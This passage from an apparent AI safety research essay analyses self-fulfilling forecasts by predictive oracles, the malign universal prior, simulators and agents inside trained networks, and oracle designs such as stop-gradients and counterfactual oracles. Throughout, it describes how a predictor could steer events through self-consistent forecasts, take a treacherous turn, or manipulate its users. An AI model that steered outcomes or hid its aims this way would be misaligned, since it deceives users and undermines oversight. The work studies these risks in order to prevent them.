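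But 0.1 and 0.9 tie only if the oracle limits itself to self-consistent forecasts. An oracle that maximizes its expected score can often do better with a forecast that is slightly wrong. Suppose it announces a little more than 0.9. This overstates the founder's chances, which lowers the expected score, but the announcement also makes success more likely and the result easier to predict, which raises it. For a small exaggeration, the loss grows with the square of the error and the gain grows in proportion to the error, so exaggerating slightly raises the score overall. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if reaction functions vary smoothly and randomly enough, the best forecast short of complete certainty is almost never self-consistent.

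They also give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The table shows what an oracle could gain by exaggerating in each example.

| Event | Self-consistent forecast | Its log loss (bits) | Best announcement nearby | Resulting probability | Log loss (bits) |
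|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup succeeds | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Startup succeeds | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Bank run | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Bank run | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

In both cases, announcing about 97% gives the lowest loss. The founder would welcome that forecast, but the bank's depositors would not, because it would cause a run that a forecast of 10% would have made unlikely. To produce this result, the oracle only has to minimize its own log loss and know how people respond. The result doesn't depend on simulators or a preference for simplicity.

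Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under log loss, the distance between such a forecast and the resulting probabilities is at most 0.316 times the steepest slope of the reaction function. This distance combines the errors for both outcomes, so the error in a single probability is at most about 0.22 times that slope. For the startup, where the steepest slope is 1.33, the limit is 30 percentage points and the actual error is 3. The bound limits the forecast's error, but it doesn't limit which of the two outcomes the oracle steers towards.

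A different score can reduce the error further. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistency, if the slope has a known limit. These scores penalise a mistake near some probabilities far more than the same mistake near others. They also break the tie. The exponential score in the proof favours the self-consistent forecast that gives the highest probability to whichever outcome the designers list first. An oracle trained with it would lean towards a bank run if they listed "run" before "no run". For three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

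### Training that doesn't reward influence

Engineers can also train a predictor without rewarding it for influencing events. After each forecast, they treat the resulting probability as a fixed number and move the next forecast towards it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because it blocks one part of the gradient, the calculation that shows which adjustment would improve the score fastest. With log loss, the remaining part is

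(g(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The adjustment is positive when the event is more likely than the forecast implied and negative when it is less likely, so the adjustments stop only at a self-consistent forecast. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses a forecast to match the oracle's beliefs, and the other revises those beliefs in light of the forecast. The game's only equilibria are self-consistent forecasts.

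Ordinary training on one outcome at a time works the same way on average. It compares the forecast with what happened and never calculates how a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

With a stop-gradient, the starting point breaks the tie. If the adjustments are small, a startup forecast that begins below 0.8 and a bank-run forecast that begins below 0.6 both end at 0.1. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than maximizing the score, because the forecasts are accurate and no goal guides the choice among them. They still prefer an oracle that predicts only things it can't affect.

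The reward for influence can return in other ways. If engineers try many learning methods and keep the one with the best total score over a long period, they will tend to keep one that steers events. The same happens if a system tries random forecasts, records the average score of each, and then gives the one with the best average.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not have affected. Training on such data can't distinguish an oracle that reports its honest probabilities from one that maximizes its expected score. They see some reason to expect honest reporting, because it is simpler. Both oracles must estimate probabilities, but the score-maximizer must also calculate what to report, and that extra calculation never improves its score in training.

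This is a point in favour of simplicity, but honest reporting doesn't resolve the tie between self-consistent forecasts. In one of their examples, forecasts of 80% and 30% for the same event are both self-consistent. A score-maximizer limited to these two would choose 80% because its expected log loss is 0.72 bits, compared with 0.88 for 30%. An honest reporter has no preference between them and needs some other tie-breaker.

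### Would accuracy favour predictable worlds?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model that tries to make each prediction as accurate as possible has an incentive to bring about stable, highly predictable worlds. They consider this dangerous because such worlds are not usually good. Living people, for example, are harder to predict than dead ones. They assume only that some models could plausibly maximize accuracy, not that models generally will.

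The startup is a poor test of this claim, because its failure at a forecast of 0.1 is as predictable as its success at 0.9. Longer forecasts can differ much more in predictability. Suppose someone asks an oracle to predict a diary entry, and the oracle loses 5 bits of score on each word. It would then lose 5,000 bits on a 1,000-word entry and almost nothing on a blank page. If one self-consistent forecast led the writer to give up the diary, an oracle that maximized its score would strongly prefer it to a forecast that led to a full entry. No plausible difference in the simplicity of the two forecasts would outweigh 5,000 bits.

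People's reactions provide some protection. If an oracle predicts that a plan will end in disaster, people will usually abandon the plan, so the forecast won't be self-consistent. Hubinger and colleagues reply that this excludes only futures that look bad to the forecast's readers. They may misjudge a distant and unfamiliar future, or help cause a result that none of them wants. If a trusted model predicts a fall in share prices, each investor does better by selling, even though all would prefer prices to rise.

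The incentive applies only to predictors whose optimization takes into account how their forecasts affect the outcome. Stop-gradient training doesn't create it, and neither does honest reporting. Accuracy is therefore a strong tie-breaker for the predictors that have this incentive, so the argument for simplicity as the tie-breaker has to be based on the other kinds.

### What could be simple

A preference for simplicity could apply to the forecast, to the world it describes, or to the rule that selects it.

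The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are about equally simple as numbers, because a program that prints one needs only a few more bits to subtract it from 1 and print the other. Any difference in their simplicity comes from the programming language or the wording of the question. Among written forecasts, a preference for simplicity would favour short or formulaic ones, whatever their effects.

A preference for simple worlds is much the same as the preference for predictable worlds that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A full description of the startup's world includes physical laws, starting conditions and the results of any chance events. The laws and starting conditions are the same whichever forecast the oracle gives, so only the record of chance events changes in length. That record takes about as many bits as the best forecaster's log loss. For a hundred similar startups, that is 47 bits on average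 if the oracle always announces 0.1 or always announces 0.9, and 72 bits if it always announces 0.8. A preference for simple worlds therefore leaves the same tie between 0.1 and 0.9.

A predictor that models itself still needs a rule for choosing its forecast, such as "the lowest self-consistent one" or "the first one that a search finds". Simulators could influence that choice, because the rule could be a program that runs their universe and outputs the forecast they prefer. The combined argument depends on whether such a program is simpler than the alternatives.

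### Evidence that never arrives

When forecasts don't affect events, evidence gradually corrects a bad prior. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains, switching to a different universal computer changes the bound on a universal predictor's mistakes by only a constant, whatever computable sequence it predicts.

Ties between self-consistent forecasts have no such protection. Suppose the rule "announce the lowest" takes 12 bits on one computer and "announce the highest" takes 14, while on a second computer the lengths are reversed. A predictor on each computer follows the shorter rule, which has more weight, and forecasts a long series of startups like the founder's. The first predictor always announces 0.1 and about a tenth of its startups succeed, while the second always announces 0.9 and about nine-tenths succeed. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither ever gets evidence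 about what would have happened under the other forecast, so the choice of computer determines whether most of the startups succeed, even though it changes the length of each rule by only two bits.

Hutter's agent AIXI has a similar weakness, and no theorem guarantees that its choices are nearly independent of the computer. Leike and Hutter made it stick to a chosen policy by using a prior that gives a large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after a single departure. While the agent follows the policy, the environment's predictions exactly match those of the rest of the mixture, so its weight stays the same and the agent never learns whether a departure would really end its rewards.

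Another of their priors makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter let agents break ties arbitrarily, since tied actions have the same expected reward. The predictor's tied forecasts likewise earn the same score, but they have very different effects on the founder.

The computer behind this last prior is contrived. Every program on it has at least as many bits as the agent's lifetime has steps. The startup example doesn't need a contrived computer, because two ordinary programming languages could easily differ by two bits in how they express "lowest" and "highest".

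Simulators could exploit the missing evidence. They would reproduce the data and agree with the best honest hypothesis whenever only one forecast was self-consistent. When several were, they would favour the one that suited them, and the outcome would then match it. They would not need the treacherous turn in Christiano's argument, because they would never have to make a false prediction. If the other hypotheses were exactly divided between two forecasts, any weight at all would let the simulators decide.

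### Rules that are shorter than a civilization

An exact tie between forecasts is unlikely when the weights come from program lengths. On the first computer in the example, honest hypotheses give the lowest forecast four times the weight of the highest. Simulators who wanted the highest forecast would need more than 37.5% of the total weight to reverse the choice. Even a one-bit difference in program length would raise the share they needed from almost nothing to 25%. So the preference for simplicity, which is supposed to help the simulators, usually breaks the tie that would let them decide the forecast with a small share of the weight.

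A short rule can also pick a forecast without simply naming the highest or lowest number. The predictor could start from a baseline, the probability of the event if it gives no answer. It could then privately work out what the probability would be if it announced that number, and repeat the step with each new result until the number stopped changing. For the startup, this moves the forecast from 0.4 to within 0.001 of 0.1 in about ten rounds. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* points out that a predictor may do something like this without having any goal.

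This rule needs few extra bits because a hypothesis about how people respond to forecasts already contains the reaction function and can find the baseline by leaving out the announcement. It only has to add the loop. Suppose the loop takes 30 bits. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu estimated that a universe that might contain simulators, together with an output rule, would take 128 bits to describe, with a very wide margin of error. If a civilization entered the description only to break ties, the loop would be 98 bits shorter and have about 3 × 10^29 times the weight.

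A fairer comparison allows for simulators who already have a large weight for other reasons, such as their shorter pointer to the predictor's data. Their preferences among forecasts add no bits to their hypothesis, because those preferences develop inside their universe, while the honest hypothesis still needs extra bits to specify its loop. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the malign hypothesis took 590 bits and the honest one 600. Adding the loop would increase the simulators' lead from 10 bits to 40.

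Another honest hypothesis could leave out the loop and divide its probability equally between the tied forecasts. It would lose one bit at each two-way tie, so after 30 ties it would have lost as many bits as the loop would have added to its length. Whichever hypothesis does better, ties add at most about 30 bits to the simulators' lead, which is still enough to matter because the original comparison is so uncertain.

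The simulators get this benefit only if the predictor's announcements follow their preferences. Suppose the predictor always uses the loop. A malign hypothesis that predicts an announcement of 0.9 will then be wrong, and lose weight, each time the predictor announces 0.1. Simulators can avoid this only by predicting what the loop will give, so they can't choose the forecast themselves. Ties can therefore strengthen simulators who already control the announcements, but they don't explain how simulators would gain that control.

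The loop's speed is also an advantage if the predictor uses the kind of practical approximation that nostalgebraist discusses in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Ten rounds of arithmetic take almost no time, while a civilization may need billions of years of simulated history before it has any preferences.

A rule without goals can still do harm. The founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle stays silent, and the loop reduces that chance to 10%. The rule "announce the highest" would help the founder but cause a run on the bank. It would also give the opposite result if someone asked whether the bank would survive instead of whether it would fail. The loop doesn't depend on the wording, but it may never settle if people react strongly against whatever the oracle announces.

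Rubi and Johannes discuss a tie-breaker that does serve a goal. Their oracle considers only the current question, but when two answers are equally good, it picks the one that will make later questions easier. They call this behavior certainly dangerous but can't see how training would produce it. They think the oracle would more likely give the first self-consistent forecast it found, or the most accurate one if it had several to choose from.

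### How much control a choice gives

Someone who chooses among n self-consistent forecasts controls at most log₂(n) bits of the answer. That is about 1.6 bits for the startup's three forecasts, or 1 bit if accuracy rules out 0.8. Simulators can make this choice without losing weight, but they have only a few options. An outright lie would let them announce any number, but they would usually lose weight for it.

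The simulators may need to control only one bit. In Matolcsi's story, the oracle's answer decided whether humanity would fight or surrender. But choosing between two forecasts wouldn't let the simulators pass on plans for a machine or a program for people to run, which was one of the dangers in the original argument.

Long written forecasts may leave far more for the tie-breaker to decide. Suppose an oracle writes a report on next year's economy, and 100 of its statements each have two possible versions, either of which would come true if published. If the statements don't affect one another, there are 2^100 self-consistent reports, and the choice among them carries 100 bits. At the other extreme, a report might have 2^100 possible versions, of which only two are self-consistent. People's responses then determine 99 of the 100 bits, and the tie-breaker determines only one. Nobody has measured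 which case is more typical. Many statements in a real report would affect one another, which should reduce the number of self-consistent combinations.

An agent's control also accumulates over repeated forecasts. A thousand two-way ties give it 1,000 bits, which it could use to pursue a plan and adjust it as events unfolded. A 30-bit rule without an agent can't do this. There are only about a billion rules of that length, so choosing one fixes at most 30 bits across all thousand ties. A short program could match a complicated plan only if it produced something intelligent when it ran, as the simulators' universe is supposed to.

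### Which premises survive

The original argument depends on several assumptions about the simulators and the people who use the predictor. Self-fulfilling forecasts remove one, change some of the others and add two.

| Premise | Effect of self-fulfilling forecasts |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve in a universe with a short description | None |
| They find a short output rule and copy the right data | None |
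| They know which forecast would serve them | Fewer forecasts to compare, but they must also predict how people will respond |
| People discover a false forecast too late | No longer needed |
| The agents' hypothesis outweighs the honest ones | Still needed, unless the honest ones are almost evenly divided |
| Several self-consistent forecasts are about equally accurate | New requirement |
| No simpler rule chooses among them | New requirement |

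The simulators gain most from no longer having to hide a false forecast. The feedback that Christiano thought could protect people from malign hypotheses does not protect them from a forecast that comes true.

Working out which forecast they want becomes easier in one way and harder in another. If only three forecasts were self-consistent, they could compare three futures instead of the effects of every possible lie. But to find those three, they would first need an accurate reaction function for people in another universe, and a small error in it could lead them to mistake a false forecast for a self-consistent one.

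The last requirement in the table is the hardest to meet. Short rules without agents are easy to find, and a preference for simplicity strongly favours them over a civilization unless the civilization already has most of the weight for other reasons. Simplicity alone is therefore unlikely to give simulators the choice. If the universal prior is malign anyway, ties would make the simulators' position more secure, because they could use their influence without losing it.

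The forecast depends on the choice of universal computer even if there are no simulators or other agents. A small, arbitrary feature of a programming language could determine whether there is a bank run or an ordinary week, and the predictor's record would look equally good either way. More data would not correct the choice of forecast, so anyone who wanted a different one would have to find and change the tie-breaking rule.

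## Do trained neural networks inherit the problem?

Trained neural networks inherit part of the problem. They tend to favour simple explanations of their data, as a universal predictor does, but they can't run a universe in which simulators might evolve. A network could still reason about simulators without running their universe, and training might directly produce an agent inside the network. Ordinary training data also don't determine how a network will forecast once people act on its answers.

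### How strongly networks prefer simple functions

A neural network calculates its outputs from its inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. A large network can fit the same examples with an enormous number of different functions, most of which would give useless answers on new inputs. Trained networks usually do much better, so they must have a helpful inductive bias, which is a tendency to learn some of these functions rather than others.

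Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this bias on a problem small enough to analyse in detail. The network takes seven bits as input and outputs yes or no. Each function it can compute is therefore a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. The researchers gave an untrained ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard compression method could shorten its list of outputs. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability, much as each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the universal prior.

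Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions but roughly halves the chance that a network with random weights computes any particular one. These effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. Picking a function uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The networks did well when the correct function was simple. To find out whether their preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered networks still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability,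 but complex functions are so numerous that this preference was too weak to offset them, and the networks made far more mistakes on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

Most of the preference for simple functions was present before training began. Mingard and colleagues could predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be by combining how likely random weights were to produce functions of each complexity with how well those functions fit the examples. They found a similar pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too large for the same calculation. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that the training procedure adds.

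Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proved that in one simplified layered system, adding layers is enough to make the probability of an output fall exponentially with its complexity.

### Why a simple function is different from a short program

The universal prior weights a program only by its length, regardless of its running time or how irregular its output looks. The compression method in the network experiments measures complexity by finding repeated patterns in the answers. A short program can generate the digits of pi, but the digits contain few repetitions, so a method like this would give them almost as high a complexity score as coin tosses.

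The malign-prior argument depends on this difference because it needs short programs that produce complicated histories, such as Conway's Game of Life. Simulators gain nothing from a bias towards outputs with obvious patterns. The researchers used compression to estimate complexity because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, and other measures gave similar results. But experiments with lists of 128 answers can't show whether a network would favour a short program that needed billions of steps to produce its output.

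A treacherous turn also affects complexity differently in a trained network. In Xu's account, the simulators' decision to alter a forecast adds nothing to the length of their program, because it follows from the history of their universe. If the bias applies to the function that the network computes, an honest function with one exception is more complex than the honest function. Specifying one exception takes 7 bits if there are 128 possible questions and about 30 bits if there are a billion. It takes fewer bits if the exceptions follow a simple rule, such as altering every forecast about banks.

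A preference for regular functions would not break ties between self-consistent forecasts, because always choosing the higher forecast is as regular as always choosing the lower one. For functions that answer yes or no, the symmetry can be exact. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights turns every yes into a no, so if the starting weights are drawn from a distribution centred on zero, a function and its opposite are equally likely before training. For a universal predictor, a two-bit difference in program length between "lowest" and "highest" could determine whether most startups succeed or fail. A network with this symmetry has no such preference at the start, so its training examples or its particular random weights would have to break the tie.

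The random weights alone can greatly change which function a network learns. In the seven-bit experiments, the researchers trained 1,000 networks on each of several targets, and networks that fit the same examples perfectly computed many different functions. Two networks with the same design and training data could therefore give the founder different forecasts, each of which would come true.

### Networks trained on random programs

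Training a network on the output of random programs could bring its inductive bias closer to a preference for shorter programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). If coin tosses determine the programs, their outputs occur with the frequencies that the universal prior assigns. A network that reached the lowest possible log loss on unlimited output of this kind would make the universal predictor's forecasts. To reach that loss, the network must be able to represent those forecasts and training must be able to find them, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic.

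Some random programs never stop, so the researchers limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. They trained several kinds of network on 64 million of the resulting sequences. The networks included transformers, the design behind large language models.

Larger networks made better predictions. All of them beat a rough benchmark based on the programs that generated the sequences, even though the networks never saw those programs. The researchers also trained networks on a separate family of random sources for which the best possible predictor is known, and the largest transformer matched that predictor. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate at unfamiliar tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers trained on that separate family of sources, or on those tasks, did poorly when sequences were four times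 as long as in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are as general as the universal predictor.

The limits on the programs also kept simulators out of the training data. With 200 memory cells, a program could store a Game of Life grid of about 14 by 14 cells, and in 1,000 steps it could update every cell at most five times. No civilization could evolve in such a world. Engineers could relax the limits as networks improve, but to include the simulators' universe in the training data, they would have to run it themselves.

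According to Li and Teng, a 2026 paper by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues set this method within a wider theory of compression and identified imperfect training as an important open problem. Li and Teng's own work on that problem showed that a predictor can be almost ideal on average and still fail badly on a rare source. They also considered families of related tasks. If a family makes up a fraction λ of the training data, and the network's total log loss is within η bits of the ideal, the extra error on that family is at most of the order of

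log(1/λ) + η/λ.

For a family that makes up one sequence in a thousand, the second term is a thousand times η. Engineers can reduce this term by adding more examples from that family, but they have to know in advance which forecasts will matter.

A network trained on a limited number of sequences may assign zero probability to something that never appeared in them, and if that thing happens, the log loss is infinite. A universal predictor avoids this because it assigns every finite sequence of symbols a nonzero probability. Critics of the error bound worried about agents who save their mistakes for an important moment. A trained network could make an equally damaging mistake at such a moment because similar moments were rare in its training data, and an outside observer could not tell whether the mistake was deliberate or accidental.

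### Approximations that never come to agree

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, questions whether practical approximations share the universal predictor's main advantages. Critics object that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer, and supporters reply that predictors based on different computers almost always converge as data accumulate. Because nobody can calculate the universal predictor's forecasts, supporters also recommend approximations that a computer can run. Neth shows that these two responses conflict, because two such approximations may never converge.

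The proof uses an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. If a program always contradicts a predictor that a computer can run, as the program in Leike and Hutter's proof does, the predictor assigns zero probability to the program's infinite sequence. A second approximation may assign that sequence a positive probability. If it does, a theorem that Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 implies that it also assigns a positive probability to the two predictors approaching complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

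Two simple predictors illustrate this. The first treats every bit as a fair coin toss, regardless of the earlier bits. The second gives half its initial weight to fair coin tosses and half to a program that prints only zeros. After ten zeros, the second predictor gives another zero a probability of 0.9995, while the first still gives it 0.5. As the zeros continue, the second predictor's probability that no 1 will ever appear approaches 1, while the first's stays at 0.

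Designers could make all acceptable approximations converge by requiring them to rule out the same sequences. But they would then be assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

Simulators might therefore influence some approximations and not others. One approximation might exclude their universe with a time limit while another includes it, and the two sets of forecasts might never converge, even with more data. Neth's result shows only that such disagreement is possible, and networks trained on similar text may agree closely on most questions. But a good approximation won't necessarily end up making the same forecasts as the universal predictor, whether or not those forecasts are malign.

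### Reasoning about simulators without running them

A network that can't simulate a universe could still draw conclusions about who might be simulating it. Language models learn from text in which people discuss the idea at length. Matolcsi's oracle needed only reasonable guesses about how many simulations other civilizations run and what those civilizations want.

Hubinger and colleagues call this danger anthropic capture. A predictor that believed its training data came from a simulation might forecast ordinary events up to some point, then a sudden change that the simulation's operators introduce. A future malign AI that ran many simulations of the predictor to influence it could make it predict almost anything.

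The risk depends on how the predictor represents its "camera", the process that turns events in the world into data. For a language model, the camera is everything that happens between an event and the training text, including what people write online and how engineers collect and filter it. A model might represent this process specifically, with some details left uncertain but only physical processes that exist in the world today included. If that representation is correct, there is no reason for the model to forecast what a simulated camera would show, because that is a different camera.

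Another model might treat the source of its data as unknown and search through every possible source, as Solomonoff induction does. Its hypotheses would then include simulated cameras, making anthropic capture possible.

This is the same difficulty that Wyeth and Kosoy found in the universal prior. In the earlier example with invented numbers, specifying where to read the output took 300 of the honest hypothesis's 600 bits. A model that starts with the correct camera doesn't need those 300 bits, and it never evaluates the simulators' 590-bit alternative.

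Nobody knows whether ordinary training produces models that consider simulations. A network can predict its training data well without considering them, so it may never use capacity to represent them. But if it learns a general method of searching for explanations, that search will include simulations as a side effect. It might also learn to dismiss simulators on principle, like someone who refuses to give in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues think this would be hard to achieve in a system that only predicts, and would probably require training something more like an agent.

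The question a person asks can also increase the risk. If someone asks what would follow from a very lucky result on a random number generator, the model may assign a higher probability to being in a simulation, because someone could arrange such a coincidence there. Adding details to the question doesn't rule out a simulation, which could contain the same details. The researchers conclude that engineers would probably have to examine the model's internal workings to be confident that it had the right kind of camera.

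Training provides some protection against crude capture. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text that records no interventions by simulators, so it has little reason to predict one in an ordinary setting. This doesn't help if the model expects simulators to wait for one important decision before intervening. It also doesn't help with self-fulfilling forecasts, because nothing unusual has to happen. A model that believed simulators wanted the founder's startup to fail could forecast a 0.1 chance of success, and the probable failure would then look like confirmation. Bunthut's story about the metal box works the same way.

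### What historical data leave undecided

In Rubi and Johannes's example, an oracle's loss on the historical data is the same whether or not it takes its own influence into account, because its influence on past events was always zero. Several rules can therefore achieve the same training loss and make different predictions only when people begin to act on the oracle's answers.

The founder's reaction function shows how large the disagreement can be. All four rules in this table would make the same forecasts about events they couldn't influence.

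| What the network learned to forecast | Announcement | Founder's chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if it gave no answer | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| What would happen if people heard the forecast in the row above | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| The number that this process reaches if it continues | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Whatever earns the best expected score | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A predictor that follows the first rule is consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores all effects of a forecast when choosing it. Its forecast is wrong by nine percentage points, but it doesn't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. Rubi and Johannes consider this kind of predictor the safest, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to make training more likely to produce it.

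A language model may learn from its training text to consider how its own forecasts affect events. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this text probably includes predictions by earlier models and examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions. A model that applied this reasoning to its own forecasts might follow the chain of reactions for only a few steps and then fall back on some assumption about what predictors usually say. The researchers find this worrying because nobody knows what that assumption would be or which forecast it would lead to.

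A bias towards simple functions doesn't clearly favour either a model that accounts for the influence of its own forecasts or one that ignores it. Ignoring that influence means one less thing to calculate. But a model that has learned how polls affect voters and how analysts affect share prices can already do that calculation, and would need an exception to leave out its own forecasts.

Historical data also don't determine whether the oracle takes later questions into account. It might treat each question separately, which Rubi and Johannes think is a plausible result of training. Or it might try to maximize its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer, in which case it could give a worse forecast now if this led people to ask many easy questions in rapid succession. If it tried to minimize its total error instead, it would prefer people to ask fewer questions. All of these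 oracles behave the same way on the training data, because their answers there never affect which question comes next.

An oracle could also have the goal of being right in hindsight. If it could affect an event after forecasting it, it would try to make the forecast come true. The training data contain no opportunities to do this, so a low training loss doesn't rule out this goal.

These arguments concern what training allows, and Rubi and Johannes didn't measure what any trained model does. A direct test would be to ask a model for the same forecast twice, saying once that people will read the answer immediately and once that it will stay sealed until the outcome is known. If the model ignores its influence, the two forecasts should match. A difference would show that the model can account for its influence when a question mentions it, but not whether it does so in ordinary use.

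### When training includes the consequences

Many systems keep learning after people start using them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, 2020) studies what can happen when an algorithm's predictions or behaviour change the data it receives later. One of its settings is a simulated recommendation service whose choices affect which users it has.

Such a service can improve its score by learning what its users like, as its designers intend, or by changing who its users are. Suppose it predicts choices correctly 90% of the time for half its users and 60% of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If it annoys the less predictable users into leaving until they make up only a fifth of the total, its accuracy rises to 84% without it learning anything new about anyone.

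Krueger calls such an incentive hidden if the system could benefit from the change but training doesn't lead the system to pursue it, and argues that designers should keep the incentive hidden. Changing the learning algorithm or how engineers train the system can reveal the incentive and produce unexpected behaviour. For example, training that only compares each prediction with a current user's choice doesn't reward the service for driving people away, but selecting the most accurate of several versions after six months might. Designers who manage the incentive can discourage a whole class of strategies, such as manipulating people's preferences, without predicting each one.

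Even a consequence-blind predictor can reach a self-fulfilling forecast if engineers keep retraining it on recent events. Suppose the first version learns from startups that had no forecast, and its announced forecast for each new startup is 0.40. The second version learns from the results, and its announced forecast is 0.31. Later versions' forecasts continue down towards the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.10.

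Each version in this series accurately describes its training data without modeling its own influence. Repeated retraining carries out the same loop that a self-referential predictor could run privately before announcing anything. Language models could go through a similar process, since Hubinger and colleagues note that a new model may learn from text that a close predecessor influenced. To prevent this, engineers would have to keep all effects of deployed forecasts out of the training data.

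### Agents that training could produce directly

Christiano believes that neural networks face a version of the malign-prior problem that doesn't require a simulated universe. Training a network amounts to using a prior, because the network's design makes some functions easier to reach than others. People would choose a different prior after careful thought. An intelligent reasoner can rule out many possibilities before seeing any data, such as worlds in which it couldn't exist or in which its choices wouldn't matter. It may therefore start with a better prior than the network's.

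If such a reasoner is easy enough to describe, a learning method may fit its data best by building one and using its predictions. The reasoner in the original argument evolves in a simple universe, but training could also produce one in a neural network by adjusting the weights. Christiano expects this to be a realistic risk for networks that answer questions in ordinary language, because an agent that reasons about how people use language might be the simplest thing that answers them well.

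Large amounts of training data make this more plausible, because the number of bits a reasoner saves grows with every word while its description stays the same length. If a reasoner takes a billion bits to describe and saves a thousandth of a bit on each of ten trillion words, it saves ten billion bits in total, ten times the length of its description.

But this calculation explains only why training might produce a good reasoner, and a good reasoner doesn't have to be malign. Christiano also argues that many different goals give an agent a reason to predict well during training, and that some of them may be easier to specify than honest prediction. An agent with one of these goals could take a treacherous turn once people could no longer check its forecasts. The evidence on simplicity bias doesn't show how likely this is, because networks with seven-bit inputs are far too limited to contain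 such an agent.

Christiano also worries that, even without treachery, a poor prior may generalize well enough for agents with simple goals but badly on the harder questions that people care about. This would put AI systems that try to help people at a disadvantage. He considers it unclear how serious either problem will be in practice, but thinks there is a reasonable chance that they will matter. He proposes giving the original system a prior good enough that no agent inside it can do better. A network will always be an imperfect approximation, so the aim is only that it shouldn't be able to learn a prior that predictably outperforms its own.

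Self-fulfilling forecasts would make an agent inside a network harder to detect because it could serve its goal without making a false forecast. They help simulators for the same reason. The agent would also have an advantage over the simulators, because a network trained on human writing may already have a good model of how people respond to forecasts.

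## Can a predictor be designed so that nothing is left to choose?

Designers have proposed several ways to stop a predictor from choosing among self-consistent forecasts. They can ask for a forecast that nobody will read, or for a separate forecast for each possible response. They can leave the choice to ordinary code that people can inspect, or have the predictor report a whole set of forecasts. Each proposal removes or relocates at least some of the choice, but takes its probabilities from the predictor's posterior, the weights its hypotheses have after it updates on the data. If that posterior already favours simulators, the proposals help much less.

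### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what will happen if nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. They call this an erasure. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a score of zero and only then read its answer. The oracle's reward is

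R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity it was asked about, o is its answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and in those cases the answer can't influence F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given an erasure. That is one number, so there is no tie to break. For the founder's startup, it is 0.40.

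Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The only self-consistent forecast would be 10.5. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased instead of published. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

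The design doesn't need a reward. Christiano asked whether a plain sequence predictor would work, and Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would. The idea could therefore also apply to a universal predictor. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning.

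Heitzig objects that a counterfactual forecast describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it knows that its premise, "nobody reads this", is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast can be wrong for that reader. For example, the founder who reads a forecast of 40% actually has a 31% chance. This objection is strong when people want to know what will happen to them, but weaker when they want a warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. A forecast of the disaster that would occur if nobody heard about it gives them that warning.

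### Several oracles and repeated questions

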